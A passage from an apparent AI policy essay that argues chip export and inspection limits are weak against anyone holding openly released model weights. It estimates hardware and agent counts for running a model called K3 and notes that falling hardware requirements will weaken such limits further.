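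Chips would still limit how much a holder of finished weights could do with the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes tracking advanced chips and keeping powerful weights from terrorists and other dangerous groups. When weights are openly released, only the control on chips remains.

That control works poorly against someone who needs only one copy. Scher and colleagues' agreement sets a limit of 16 H100s. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory, so if inspectors compared chips by speed, 16 H200s would be within the limit and could run K3. A rule that also counted memory would prevent this only if inspectors could find such small clusters. The limit on post-training, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, would allow K3 to be trained on about 160 billion more tokens, five times the rough estimate of the tokens in all the Claude answers that Anthropic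 accused Chinese companies of collecting.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Running a model as capable as K3 will probably also come to require less hardware, so a limit on chips that prevents someone from running one today may not do so in two years.

Chip controls matter much more against someone who wants to use a model at large scale. At 10% utilisation, 16 H200s running K3 could produce about 7,600 tokens a second, enough for 76 agents writing 100 tokens a second each, if the chips had enough memory for that many conversations. At the same utilisation, 35,000 GB300s could support about 420,000 agents. A few dozen agents might be enough for one serious cyberattack. A government that wanted to automate a large part of its research or run thousands of attacks at once would need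 a data centre, which inspectors are much more likely to find.
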